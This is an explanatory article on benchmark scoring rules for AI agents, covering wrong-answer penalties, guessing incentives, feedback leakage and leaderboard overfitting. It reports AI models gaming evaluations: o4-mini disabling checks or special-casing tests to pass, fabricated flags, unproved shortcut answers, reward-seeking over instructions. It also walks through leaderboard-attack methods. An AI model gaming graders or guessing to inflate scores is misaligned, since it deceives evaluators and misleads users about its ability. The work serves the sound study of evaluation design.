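# Free submissions and wrong-answer penalties in AI agent benchmarks

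## What a benchmark's scoring rule consists of

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that act on their own, together with a scoring rule that turns correct, wrong and withheld answers into points. Many scoring rules give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, and some benchmarks also let the agent try again after a failure. A submission is "free" if getting it wrong lowers neither the agent's score nor its number of remaining attempts. When submissions are free, an agent does best by guessing whenever it is unsure. Evaluators can discourage this by capping the number of submissions, or by deducting points for each submission or each wrong answer.

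### From task to headline score

Researchers now use the term "AI agent" to mean a language model inside a program that lets it use tools. The model reads the task, issues a command and uses the result to choose its next step, sometimes for more than a hundred rounds. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if its environment is complex, if it needs little supervision, and if the model rather than a fixed script directs the sequence of steps. A program that searches a code repository, edits four files and runs the tests is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that answers a trivia question from memory hardly qualifies.

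Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. During the trial the agent makes a submission, which may be an answer, a patch, a file or a string of code. A grader then checks whether the submission is correct. The grader can be a program, another language model or a person. The headline score is usually the share of tasks the agent got right.

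A benchmark counts an answer as wrong if its grader rejects it, even if the answer is correct. Graders often check results because an agent's account of its work may be false. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. But graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive program around the model.

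### The five choices

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide the purpose of a test first, since the purpose shapes how they should score it. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. A scoring rule sets five things: the points for a correct answer, for a wrong answer, and for abstaining, the number of submissions allowed, and the feedback given after each submission.

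A correct answer nearly always earns 1 point, though some benchmarks give fractions for partial work. A wrong answer earns 0 or loses points. The wrong-answer penalty, L, is the number of points a wrong answer loses when a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. An agent abstains when it declines to answer or reports that the task is unsolved. Many benchmarks have no category for abstention, so an agent that honestly reports that it could not fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken fix. The evaluator has then assigned a value to abstaining without considering what it should be.

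If an agent may submit more than once, the evaluator also has to decide which submission counts. On the agentic version of WeirdML, a set of 17 machine-learning tasks, an agent can submit code up to five times and the best result counts. If the last submission counted instead, the agent would have to judge when to stop. Counting the first would measure what the agent can do without feedback from the grader.

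Repeating the whole trial has much the same effect as allowing more submissions. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of 13 hacking exercises from Google DeepMind, describes the original rule as running each exercise ten times and reporting success if any run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of runs. Its average score is 0.2, but under the any-of-ten rule it passes with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Researchers call this probability pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

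Feedback is what the grader reveals after a submission. It can be nothing, a pass or fail, a score, or a result for each test. Sometimes receiving feedback reduces the points an agent can earn. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents on BOTS v1, a question set from the software company Splunk about recorded computer attacks. Each wrong answer reveals the next hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with more correct answers than Claude Opus 4.8 (97.8% against 96.8%) but fewer points (91.4% of the total against 93.9%). Questions carry different weights, so the hints may not explain the whole reversal.

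Developers can easily make these choices by accident. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), allows one submission by default, and the *ReAct Agent* page of its manual shows how to allow more by changing one number. On May 1, 2026, the maintainers of the Google DeepMind exercises corrected an error that had set the submission limit to the message limit, 50 by default, so an agent that should have had one try at the flag had up to 50. A similar error, with a turn limit in place of the message limit, was corrected the same day in Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*. Neither error can have lasted more than ten days, because the component involved had become the default only on April 21.

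### A factual question, a software repair and a flag

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each. SimpleQA tests models answering from memory, so it is not an agent benchmark, but it shows the scoring choices in a simple form. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The model gets one reply per question and no feedback. The grader, also a language model, marks the reply as correct ("Wout Weghorst"), incorrect or not attempted ("I don't know"). A reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is marked incorrect, so a model cannot get credit by listing several candidates.

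The scoring rule must also assign points to correct answers, errors and abstentions. The simplest score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, which treats errors and abstentions alike. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that subtracts a penalty for each error, and the choice between the two can change which model ranks higher. In their results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 35%. GPT-4o leads by nine points on percentage correct. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2. A penalty of 0.4 points is enough to put Claude ahead.

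*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example for software repair. It contains 2,294 problems collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The agent receives a codebase and an "issue", typically a bug report or feature request, and returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the agent is not meant to see. Some of these tests fail before the repair and should pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing, so that a fix in one place does not break something elsewhere. Many published results use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked.

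On SWE-bench, a patch that passes every test earns 1, and every other outcome earns 0. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that those other outcomes include partial fixes, patches that cause new problems, and runs that produce no valid patch. An agent therefore loses nothing by submitting a patch that is likely to be wrong. It can write and run its own tests before submitting, but it submits only one final patch and gets no feedback from the hidden tests. According to SWE-bench, the public leaderboard also includes "multi-rollout" systems, which attempt a task several times before choosing which patch to submit.

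In a "capture the flag" security exercise, the agent must break into a system or defeat a cipher to recover a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) assembled 40 such tasks from hacking competitions. The right string earns 1 and any other string earns 0. The original rules ended the run after the agent's first submission. Later, Inspect Evals' *Cybench* set a default limit of three incorrect submissions, and Kassianik and colleagues also allowed three. Their grader looks for the flag anywhere inside the submission, so an agent could apparently put several candidates into one submission, which SimpleQA's grader rules out.

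GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks in that study. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 of its trials before using any tools. Kassianik and colleagues list refusals in a separate column because the score alone doesn't distinguish a model that declined to hack from one that tried and failed.

| Choice | SimpleQA | SWE-bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 if every test passes | 1 |
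| Wrong answer | 0, or a loss under the penalty version | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | 0, with a separate count | 0 | 0 |
| Submissions | One | One final patch | One originally, three in later versions |
| Feedback | None | None from the hidden tests | None originally; the chance to continue reveals a failure in later versions |

### Probability, expected score and calibration

Whether a submission is worth making depends on how likely it is to be right. Suppose an agent has traced a bug to four functions and has no reason to suspect one more than another. If it picks one at random and repairs it soundly, the submission has a 0.25 probability of being correct.

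The expected score is the average the agent would get if it faced the same situation many times. If the agent has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L. With no penalty, the random repair has an expected score of 0.25, against 0 for abstaining. With L = 1, the expected score of the random repair falls to 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so the agent does better by saying that it has not found the bug.

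This arithmetic helps an agent only if it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and results. If an agent gives 40 answers at 75% confidence, about 30 of them should be right. If only 20 are, then under a penalty of L = 2 the agent expects to gain 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 points per answer but loses half a point on average. Wei and colleagues asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer and found that the percentages were consistently too high, though higher ones did go with higher accuracy. They also put each question to the models 100 times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched the accuracy, so how often a model repeats an answer can indicate its reliability even when its stated percentages are too high.

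### Guessing, iteration and exploiting the grader

An agent guesses when it submits an answer without good grounds. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test records for agents that had gained points in unintended ways. On Cybench, agents often made up flags by combining words and clues from the task description. The attempts are understandable, since one real flag is the phrase "mistakes-off-the-page" inside a standard wrapper. All 14 models in CAISI's comparison tried this on at least one task, and none ever succeeded.

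Legitimate iteration and repeated guessing can look similar in a log, because both produce a string of rejected submissions. An engineer who learns that a test failed, works out why and repairs the code is using feedback to improve the work. UK AISI defends allowing multiple submissions because this is often a good model of how people fix bugs. An agent that changes a number at random after each failure is only guessing. A tight limit on submissions stops both, which is a drawback if the evaluator wants to measure debugging.

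Exploiting the grader means gaining points without doing the task. When OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, it disabled the check instead. CAISI found that o4-mini passed the tests on five of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by removing checks or adding special cases for the tests. A wrong-answer penalty would not have deterred this, because the grader marked these submissions correct.

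CAISI lists flag guessing as a form of unsuccessful cheating. This is partly justified, since a lucky guess would earn the point without the break-in. But an agent that guesses doesn't tamper with the grader and still depends on its scoring, so a penalty for wrong answers or a cap on submissions can change the agent's behaviour. Grouping guessing with cheating obscures which remedy would work.

Some cases stay unclear even with the full record. WeirdML's grader gives each submitted script 120 seconds to train a model and then apply it. Claude Opus 4.7, on five tasks, and GPT-5.5, on four, instead trained the model beforehand, encoded the result as a long string of text and pasted it into the script. No rule forbade it, and the scores stand. *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, holds that what matters for a measurement is the evaluator's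 intent, whether or not the agent broke a written rule. By that test, whether this was cheating depends on whether WeirdML's designer meant the 120 seconds to limit training or only to keep the grading short.

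## Why guessing pays when a wrong answer costs nothing

An agent can also gain points within the rules by submitting answers that are probably wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) explains why most scoring rules reward this. Three of the paper's four authors did the work at OpenAI. The paper deals with language models that answer single questions, but its argument applies to any agent that must either submit an answer or admit that it has none.

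### The argument and its proof

Kalai and colleagues consider a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. They assume that at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, and that the test-taker wants the highest expected score. The test-taker should then never abstain, even if its best answer has only a 3% chance of being right.

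The formal version, Observation 1, holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. In the proof, the test-taker has a finite list of plausible answers and knows that the grader accepts at least one of them, but not which. The chances of acceptance across the list therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a positive chance of earning the point. That answer's expected score equals its chance of acceptance, which is higher than the score of 0 for abstaining.

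If one of n listed answers is correct, the most likely one has at least a 1/n chance of being right. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so a model that guessed at random on 1,000 such questions would get about three right. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank it above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

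Observation 1 concerns the best available answer, so it doesn't imply that every guess gains something. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that on a four-option multiple-choice test, a random pick earns 0.25 points on average, even if the model knows nothing. In open-ended tasks such as writing a program, the model needs some information about the answer before a guess beats an abstention. Without that information, guessing and abstaining both earn about 0, so the agent still has no reason to abstain.

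The expected score from a guess depends on the chance that the grader accepts it, which can differ from the chance that it is true. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics, which raises the expected score of a confident bluff. The argument for guessing fails if the answer key lists "I don't know" as correct, as it does for many questions in the Bias Benchmark for QA. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and naming either of them is wrong.

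### Ten influential benchmarks

To find out how common these scoring rules are, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, and SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each use their own. The four leaderboards gave them ten benchmarks to check.

Nine of the ten benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Besides SWE-bench and HLE, these are GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard, which use multiple-choice questions or exact matching; Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which test mathematics; and IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A guess may still score higher than "I don't know" there. Under the instructions,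 an unhelpful reply, which would probably include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

HLE, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, just as SWE-bench does. It also reports each model's calibration error, which was above 70% for most models in 2025. Kalai and colleagues argue that this number cannot replace a count of false answers. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

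The survey is small, and SWE-bench is the only benchmark on its list that tests agents. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and a few accept "I don't know". But newer agent benchmarks often follow the same pattern. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, lets a model reason at length and run code before it submits an answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, tells the model in its prompt that a wrong answer and a missing answer both score 0.

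### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues' tests of two OpenAI models on the factual questions of SimpleQA show how much guessing can be worth. They ran each model twice, once with the plain question and once with a statement that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure. The table gives the results per hundred questions. The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of correct answers minus the number of errors.

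| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Points if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |

With the plain question, o4-mini's percentage correct is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each error subtracts a point, GPT-5-mini leads by more than 51 points. A penalty of about 0.08 points per error is enough to reverse the ranking. Under the full one-point penalty, both models score below 0, which is the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. Earlier figures from OpenAI show the same pattern, with 22% correct and 26% wrong for the GPT-5 model, and 24% correct and 75% wrong for o4-mini.

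When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini also led on percentage correct, by 1.6 points. The score for o4-mini hardly changed because it had already been guessing, so its original lead came from answering more often, not from greater knowledge. Guessing gave GPT-5-mini 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more errors per hundred questions, so only about 9% of its extra answers were right. Those answers would serve a user badly, but under the usual scoring rule they raised the model's score by more than a third.

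*AgenticFinBench* (2026) shows a similar reversal among financial agents. It scores responses to 230 questions on whether they meet the requirements of the task, then deducts points for false claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. These false claims appear in longer responses, so they may not be guesses at a final answer. But as on SimpleQA, the less reliable agent placed higher when false claims were ignored.

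### When there are too many answers to guess from

Benchmark designers can make guessing useless without any penalty by asking questions with a huge number of possible answers. A birthday has only 365 possibilities, but the chance of guessing a 30-digit number is practically zero. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, describe the problems in Epoch AI's benchmark as "guessproof". The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and the designers wanted the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics to be less than 1%. Reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts.

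This seems to work against blind guessing. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) ran GPT-5 32 times on each problem, then another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved. None of those 1,000 extra attempts succeeded. If each had had a 1% chance of guessing correctly, about ten would have succeeded. The test is biased, though, because problems that are easy to guess would probably have been solved already and so excluded from the ten.

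Observation 1 still holds on such a benchmark, because a tiny chance is worth more than no chance. Whether the gain is large enough to matter depends on what the agent knows when it guesses. Suppose a problem asks how many patterns of a certain kind exist for a grid of size 50, and the answer has 30 digits. An agent that works out the first eight cases may spot a formula that fits all of them. Even without a proof, applying that formula to size 50 may well give the right answer, because the agent is now choosing among a few plausible formulas rather than all 30-digit numbers. Similarly, a software bug has an unlimited number of possible patches, but an agent that has traced it to four functions has only a few sensible repairs to choose from.

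Models do guess like this on FrontierMath. For Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, fourteen mathematicians read 29 records of reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini-high, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. In one, the model formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the 13. It concedes that the answer format allows this, even though the problems were meant to be guessproof. A mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, said that they "vary greatly in guessability". Elliot Glazer, one of the benchmark's designers, attributed most of the models' solutions in the hardest of the original three tiers to heuristic shortcuts, in a remark quoted in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*.

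Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured on a larger scale how often models reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem is meant to test, for instance by guessing a formula or trying values until one fits. Depending on the model, these shortcuts made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that had earned credit. The true shares are probably higher, since the automatic judge missed 39% of the cases that human experts had identified. Before proposing an answer, one model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed".

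However, not all of these shortcuts are guesses. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive prime numbers with a given 32-digit product. It estimated that they lay near 200,162, tested the odd numbers close by and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This method avoids the intended number theory, but the matching product confirmed the answer before the model submitted it.

Ren and colleagues also told models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to abstain. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the share of correct answers fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and abstentions rose from zero to 27.3%. Correct answers with sound reasoning fell too, from 41.2% to 35.2%. A little over half of the drop in correct answers therefore came from losing answers reached by shortcuts, and the rest came from losing answers with sound reasoning.

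A benchmark can avoid rewarding guesses by requiring more than an answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. The agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A guess about whether a conjecture is true would be right about half the time, but it scores nothing without the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems. Few tasks outside mathematics allow such a complete check.

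### The cost of computation

The computation needed to produce an answer matters here only if using it lowers the agent's score. On FrontierMath it doesn't. According to Epoch AI, a model may use up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and it gets the same point whether it uses few or many. If it reaches 660,000 tokens without submitting, it has to submit an answer in its next message, so an agent that has made no progress by then has to guess.

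An agent does most of its computation while working on the problem, before it has to choose between giving a weak answer and giving none. At that point, writing "the answer is 12" takes no more tokens than writing "I could not solve this".

The cost of computation matters when an agent decides whether to keep working. If one budget covered twenty tasks, an hour spent improving a poor guess on one task would leave less for the other nineteen, and the agent might score more by moving on. Adamczewski and Bloom instead give each problem its own $300 budget, so an agent has no reason to save money for the next one. Developers may also train models to stop early because long runs are expensive, but such a model would still score more by submitting its best guess when it stopped.

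### How a scoring rule changes behaviour

The remaining premise is that the test-taker wants a high score. A language model may not know how it will be scored or have any preference about it. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes in Observation 1 that the test-taker knows the scoring rule. But the paper also compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher even if neither model knows it is being tested.

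The rule can then affect behaviour if developers choose models by their scores, if training rewards the model for its score, or if the model reasons about the grader during the task.

Selection by developers can favor guessing without the model having to do anything. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores throughout their work, including to choose data, designs and training methods. If a change makes a model admit ignorance more often, the model's percentage of correct answers usually falls, and the change looks like a failure. A team choosing by SimpleQA accuracy would pick o4-mini over GPT-5-mini. But this pressure can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI later released GPT-5-mini, which left most of the questions unanswered. Developers also use other measures. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, mentions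 that Anthropic has used a score that subtracts a point for each error.

Training can have a more direct effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and behavior that earns a reward becomes more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, training sometimes reinforces guesses but never abstentions. The model can learn the habit of answering even if it has no concept of a score. Ravikumar distinguishes this effect from selection because it occurs only when developers train on the benchmark or on tasks scored in the same way. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has been used both as a benchmark and for training.

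There is some evidence that later training makes models fabricate more, but the cause is less certain. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to models at different stages of training and checked whether the works they cited existed. The later training stages raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the fully trained models, as one would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards are the cause is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training.

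A model can also consider during the task how its answer will be scored. FrontierMath's prompt states the scoring rule. Where the rule isn't stated, the model may try to infer it. Researchers at OpenAI call a model "reward-seeking" if it has learned to pursue what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple test where a hint about the reward conflicts with a direct instruction. An early version of OpenAI's o3, which had not yet had safety training, followed the hint more often as training to improve its abilities went on. The released o3 followed it less often.

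GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when the prompt stated a scoring rule, which is evidence that a stated rule can change behaviour immediately. But the prompt also told the model to guess, so it may have been following that instruction rather than working out the best strategy. In the same paper, four larger models abstained more when the prompt offered more credit for abstaining.

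*Incentives or Ontology? (2025)* argues that language models invent things because of how they are built, rather than how they are scored. It also argues that models cannot detect when an answer lacks support, so better scoring would help little because they could not tell when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues agree that errors begin before any benchmark. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to be wrong about at least a fifth of birthdays after its initial training. In their account, scoring explains why later training doesn't remove more of these errors.

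The SimpleQA results are evidence against the stronger claim that a model cannot tell when it lacks an answer. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When it was told to guess, about 9% of its additional answers were right, assuming that its other answers stayed the same. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

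## How repeated submissions leak the answer

If an agent can submit only once, a guess with a 2% chance of being right is worth 0.02 points on average. If wrong submissions are free, the agent can keep guessing, and each new guess raises its chance of getting the point. It can also learn from each rejection, and how much it learns depends on the grader's feedback.

### The chance of success after many tries

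If each submission has probability p of being correct, independently of the others, all k submissions fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is correct, called pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 2%, an agent has a 64% chance of success after 50 submissions and 90% after 114.

Real submissions are often less independent than this. An agent that has misread the task may fail fifty times for the same reason. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are impossible for the agent, and it has a 4% chance per try on the rest. The average chance per try is still 2%, but with 50 tries per task the agent now solves only about 44% of the tasks.

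An agent that remembers its failures can also do better than the formula. If it has N equally likely candidates, one of which is right, and submits each once, its first k tries include the right answer with probability k/N. With 50 candidates, it has a 50% chance of succeeding within 25 tries, compared with 40% for an agent that picks at random and forgets its failures, and it is certain to succeed within 50. An agent that has traced a bug to four functions, and can correctly repair any of them, will pass within four submissions even if it never works out which function was at fault.

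### What a rejection reveals

A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. If the grader replies only "right" or "wrong", an agent needs about 5,000 tries on average. If the grader marks each digit, the agent needs at most ten. It submits 0000, then 1111 and so on, and keeps each digit that the grader marks correct. If the grader gives only the number of correct digits, the agent can change one digit at a time and see whether the number rises or falls, which takes at most 34 submissions.

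If a reply can take r values, k submissions can produce at most rᵏ sequences of replies, so an agent following a fixed method can distinguish at most rᵏ candidates. For example, if each digit of a four-digit code is marked right or wrong, a reply can take 16 values. Three replies then allow only 4,096 sequences, too few to distinguish all 10,000 possible codes.

With pass/fail replies, the agent needs far more tries than this limit suggests. Fourteen replies can form 16,384 different sequences, but the agent needs thousands of tries because nearly every reply is "wrong" and rules out just one code. Finding the code takes 13.3 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first guess yields about 0.0015 bits on average. An agent that could ask whether the code was above 5,000 would gain a full bit and could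 finish in 14 such questions.

An agent can find the correct answers in far fewer submissions when the grader reports a score on many items instead of a single pass or fail. Suppose a submission contains 20 yes/no answers. If the grader only passes or fails the whole list, there are about a million combinations to try. If it reports how many answers are right, the agent can submit "no" for every item and then change one answer at a time. Each change raises or lowers the score by one, which reveals the correct answer to that item, so the agent has a perfect list within 21 submissions.

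Cleverer methods can recover all the answers with fewer submissions than there are answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) compares the problem to the board game Mastermind. It cites a result of Erdős and Rényi that a number of well-chosen submissions proportional to n/log n can recover all n yes/no answers.

### Climbing a leaderboard without skill

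Organisers of machine-learning competitions faced this problem before agent benchmarks existed. On the competition platform Kaggle, competitors receive test examples without the correct answers, called labels. They submit predicted labels and see a score based on some of the examples, which determines their place on a public leaderboard. Kaggle picks the winners by their scores on the remaining examples and keeps those scores private until the end. A competitor "overfits" the public leaderboard by adapting to chance features of the public examples, so that the public score overstates how well the predictions would do on new data.

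Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to overfit without looking at the data. A competitor submits many lists of random labels and keeps those that score above 50%. The competitor then submits a final list that gives each example its most common label among the lists kept.

If a competitor submits 400 random lists of answers to a test with 4,000 yes/no labels, each list gets 2,000 labels right on average, typically give or take about 32. Roughly 200 of the lists score above half, and these average about 2,025 right, or 50.6%. Taking the majority answer for each label across these lists gets about 57% right, because each list is slightly better than chance and their random errors partly cancel. The competitor can also reverse every answer in the low-scoring lists, which turns a list that is 49.4% right into one that is 50.6% right. A vote of all 400 lists then gets about 60%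 right. Feldman and colleagues weight each list by its score, which gives about 62%. Choosing the best of the 400 lists would give only about 52%.

The gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels, so quadrupling the submissions about doubles the gain. With 1,600 random lists, the vote that includes reversed lists scores about 69%.

None of this gain carries over to fresh data, because the scores depend only on the public labels and contain no information about any others. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final list scored well above chance on those 4,000 but stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not stop the attack, which tolerates errors of up to 1/√n for n public labels, or about 1.6 percentage points here.

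A related attack has worked in a real contest. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes how its author used score feedback to get a perfect score in the first stage of a cervical cancer screening competition, ranking fourth of 848. The result shows a weakness in the scoring, but it didn't win a prize because that stage was mostly for information.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts feedback but allows unlimited submissions. The leaderboard keeps each competitor's best score. When a new submission beats that score by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score.

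This defeats the majority vote because the competitor now learns only which lists set a new record, not which ones scored above half. Among 400 random lists, only six or seven would set a record even if the margin were zero, which is too few for a useful vote.

Whatever strategy the competitor uses, the formal guarantee is that, with high probability, the displayed score differs from the true performance of the best submission so far by at most an amount of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Here k appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error under ordinary scoring can grow with the square root of k.

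The proof counts the possible histories of feedback. If the margin is 0.01, the record can improve only about 100 times, and a list of those improvements contains everything the competitor has learned from the feedback. The competitor can therefore arrive at relatively few different submissions. With enough labels, it is unlikely that any of them has a badly misleading score.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tell the competitor only whether each submission set a record. Over 50 submissions, about 14 million feedback histories could lead to a seventh record, whereas reporting full scores on 5,000 examples would allow about 10¹⁸⁵ histories. Because there are so many fewer histories, they can guarantee with 95% confidence that the seventh record's score is within 4.7 percentage points of its true value.

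The original guarantee is weak for small contests. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, even the best choice of margin limits the error to a little over 20 points, which is more than the voting attack gains. With a million labels and a million submissions, the limit is about 4 points, while the vote with reversed lists would gain 29. For smaller contests, the better evidence is an experiment in which Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to the Ladder and ran it on 4,000 labels. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from the estimated noise. The resulting error was no larger than the best of the random lists would get by luck alone.

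The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the organiser cares about, and that each example has a limited effect on the score. It covers only the best score so far, so a submission that misses the margin gets no reliable score of its own. It also assumes one account per competitor. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of accounts. A developer running a hundred agents that share their results would be like a competitor with a hundred accounts.

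*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder overfits severely when the sample is small. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the guarantee by adding randomness, so that the error shrinks roughly as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). But many agent tasks have too few examples for either version. A bug may have a dozen hidden tests, all written for that bug. A security exercise has one flag, so the Ladder gives the same feedback as an ordinary pass/fail grader.

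### When an engineer becomes a hill-climber

Hill-climbing on submissions means changing a submission repeatedly and keeping whatever raises the reported score, whether or not the underlying work improves. Engineers also rerun their tests after each fix, but they can have a reason for the fix that doesn't depend on the score. For example, an engineer might read the error message from a failed test, find that the program treats 2100 as a leap year, correct the rule because 2100 isn't one, and rerun the tests to confirm the repair.

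Another engineer raises a tolerance from 0.30 to 0.31, then to 0.32, and stops when the failing test passes. This is hill-climbing, even after only two changes, because the only reason to prefer 0.32 is that it passed. The first engineer could rerun the tests a hundred times without hill-climbing.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a hidden test fails and the engineer, without knowing why, makes the program return an empty list instead of an error, and the test then passes. The engineer made this choice because of the feedback, but may also have discovered what a vague specification required. A new test of the same behaviour would help show whether they had. Evaluators can include such a check by withholding the results of some hidden tests and seeing whether those results improve along with the others.

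Leakage also depends on how large an improvement must be before it is accepted. Blum and Hardt observe that analysts who use hidden data only to check whether a new version scores well above the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder algorithm. The danger comes from accepting gains so small that they could be noise. At the extreme, the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sometimes resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

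That trick fails on software tests that give the same result every time. If the tests cover everything the program must do, an engineer cannot overfit to them, because passing them is the task. But tests usually cover only a sample of the requirements, which makes overfitting possible.

### How much Kaggle competitors overfit

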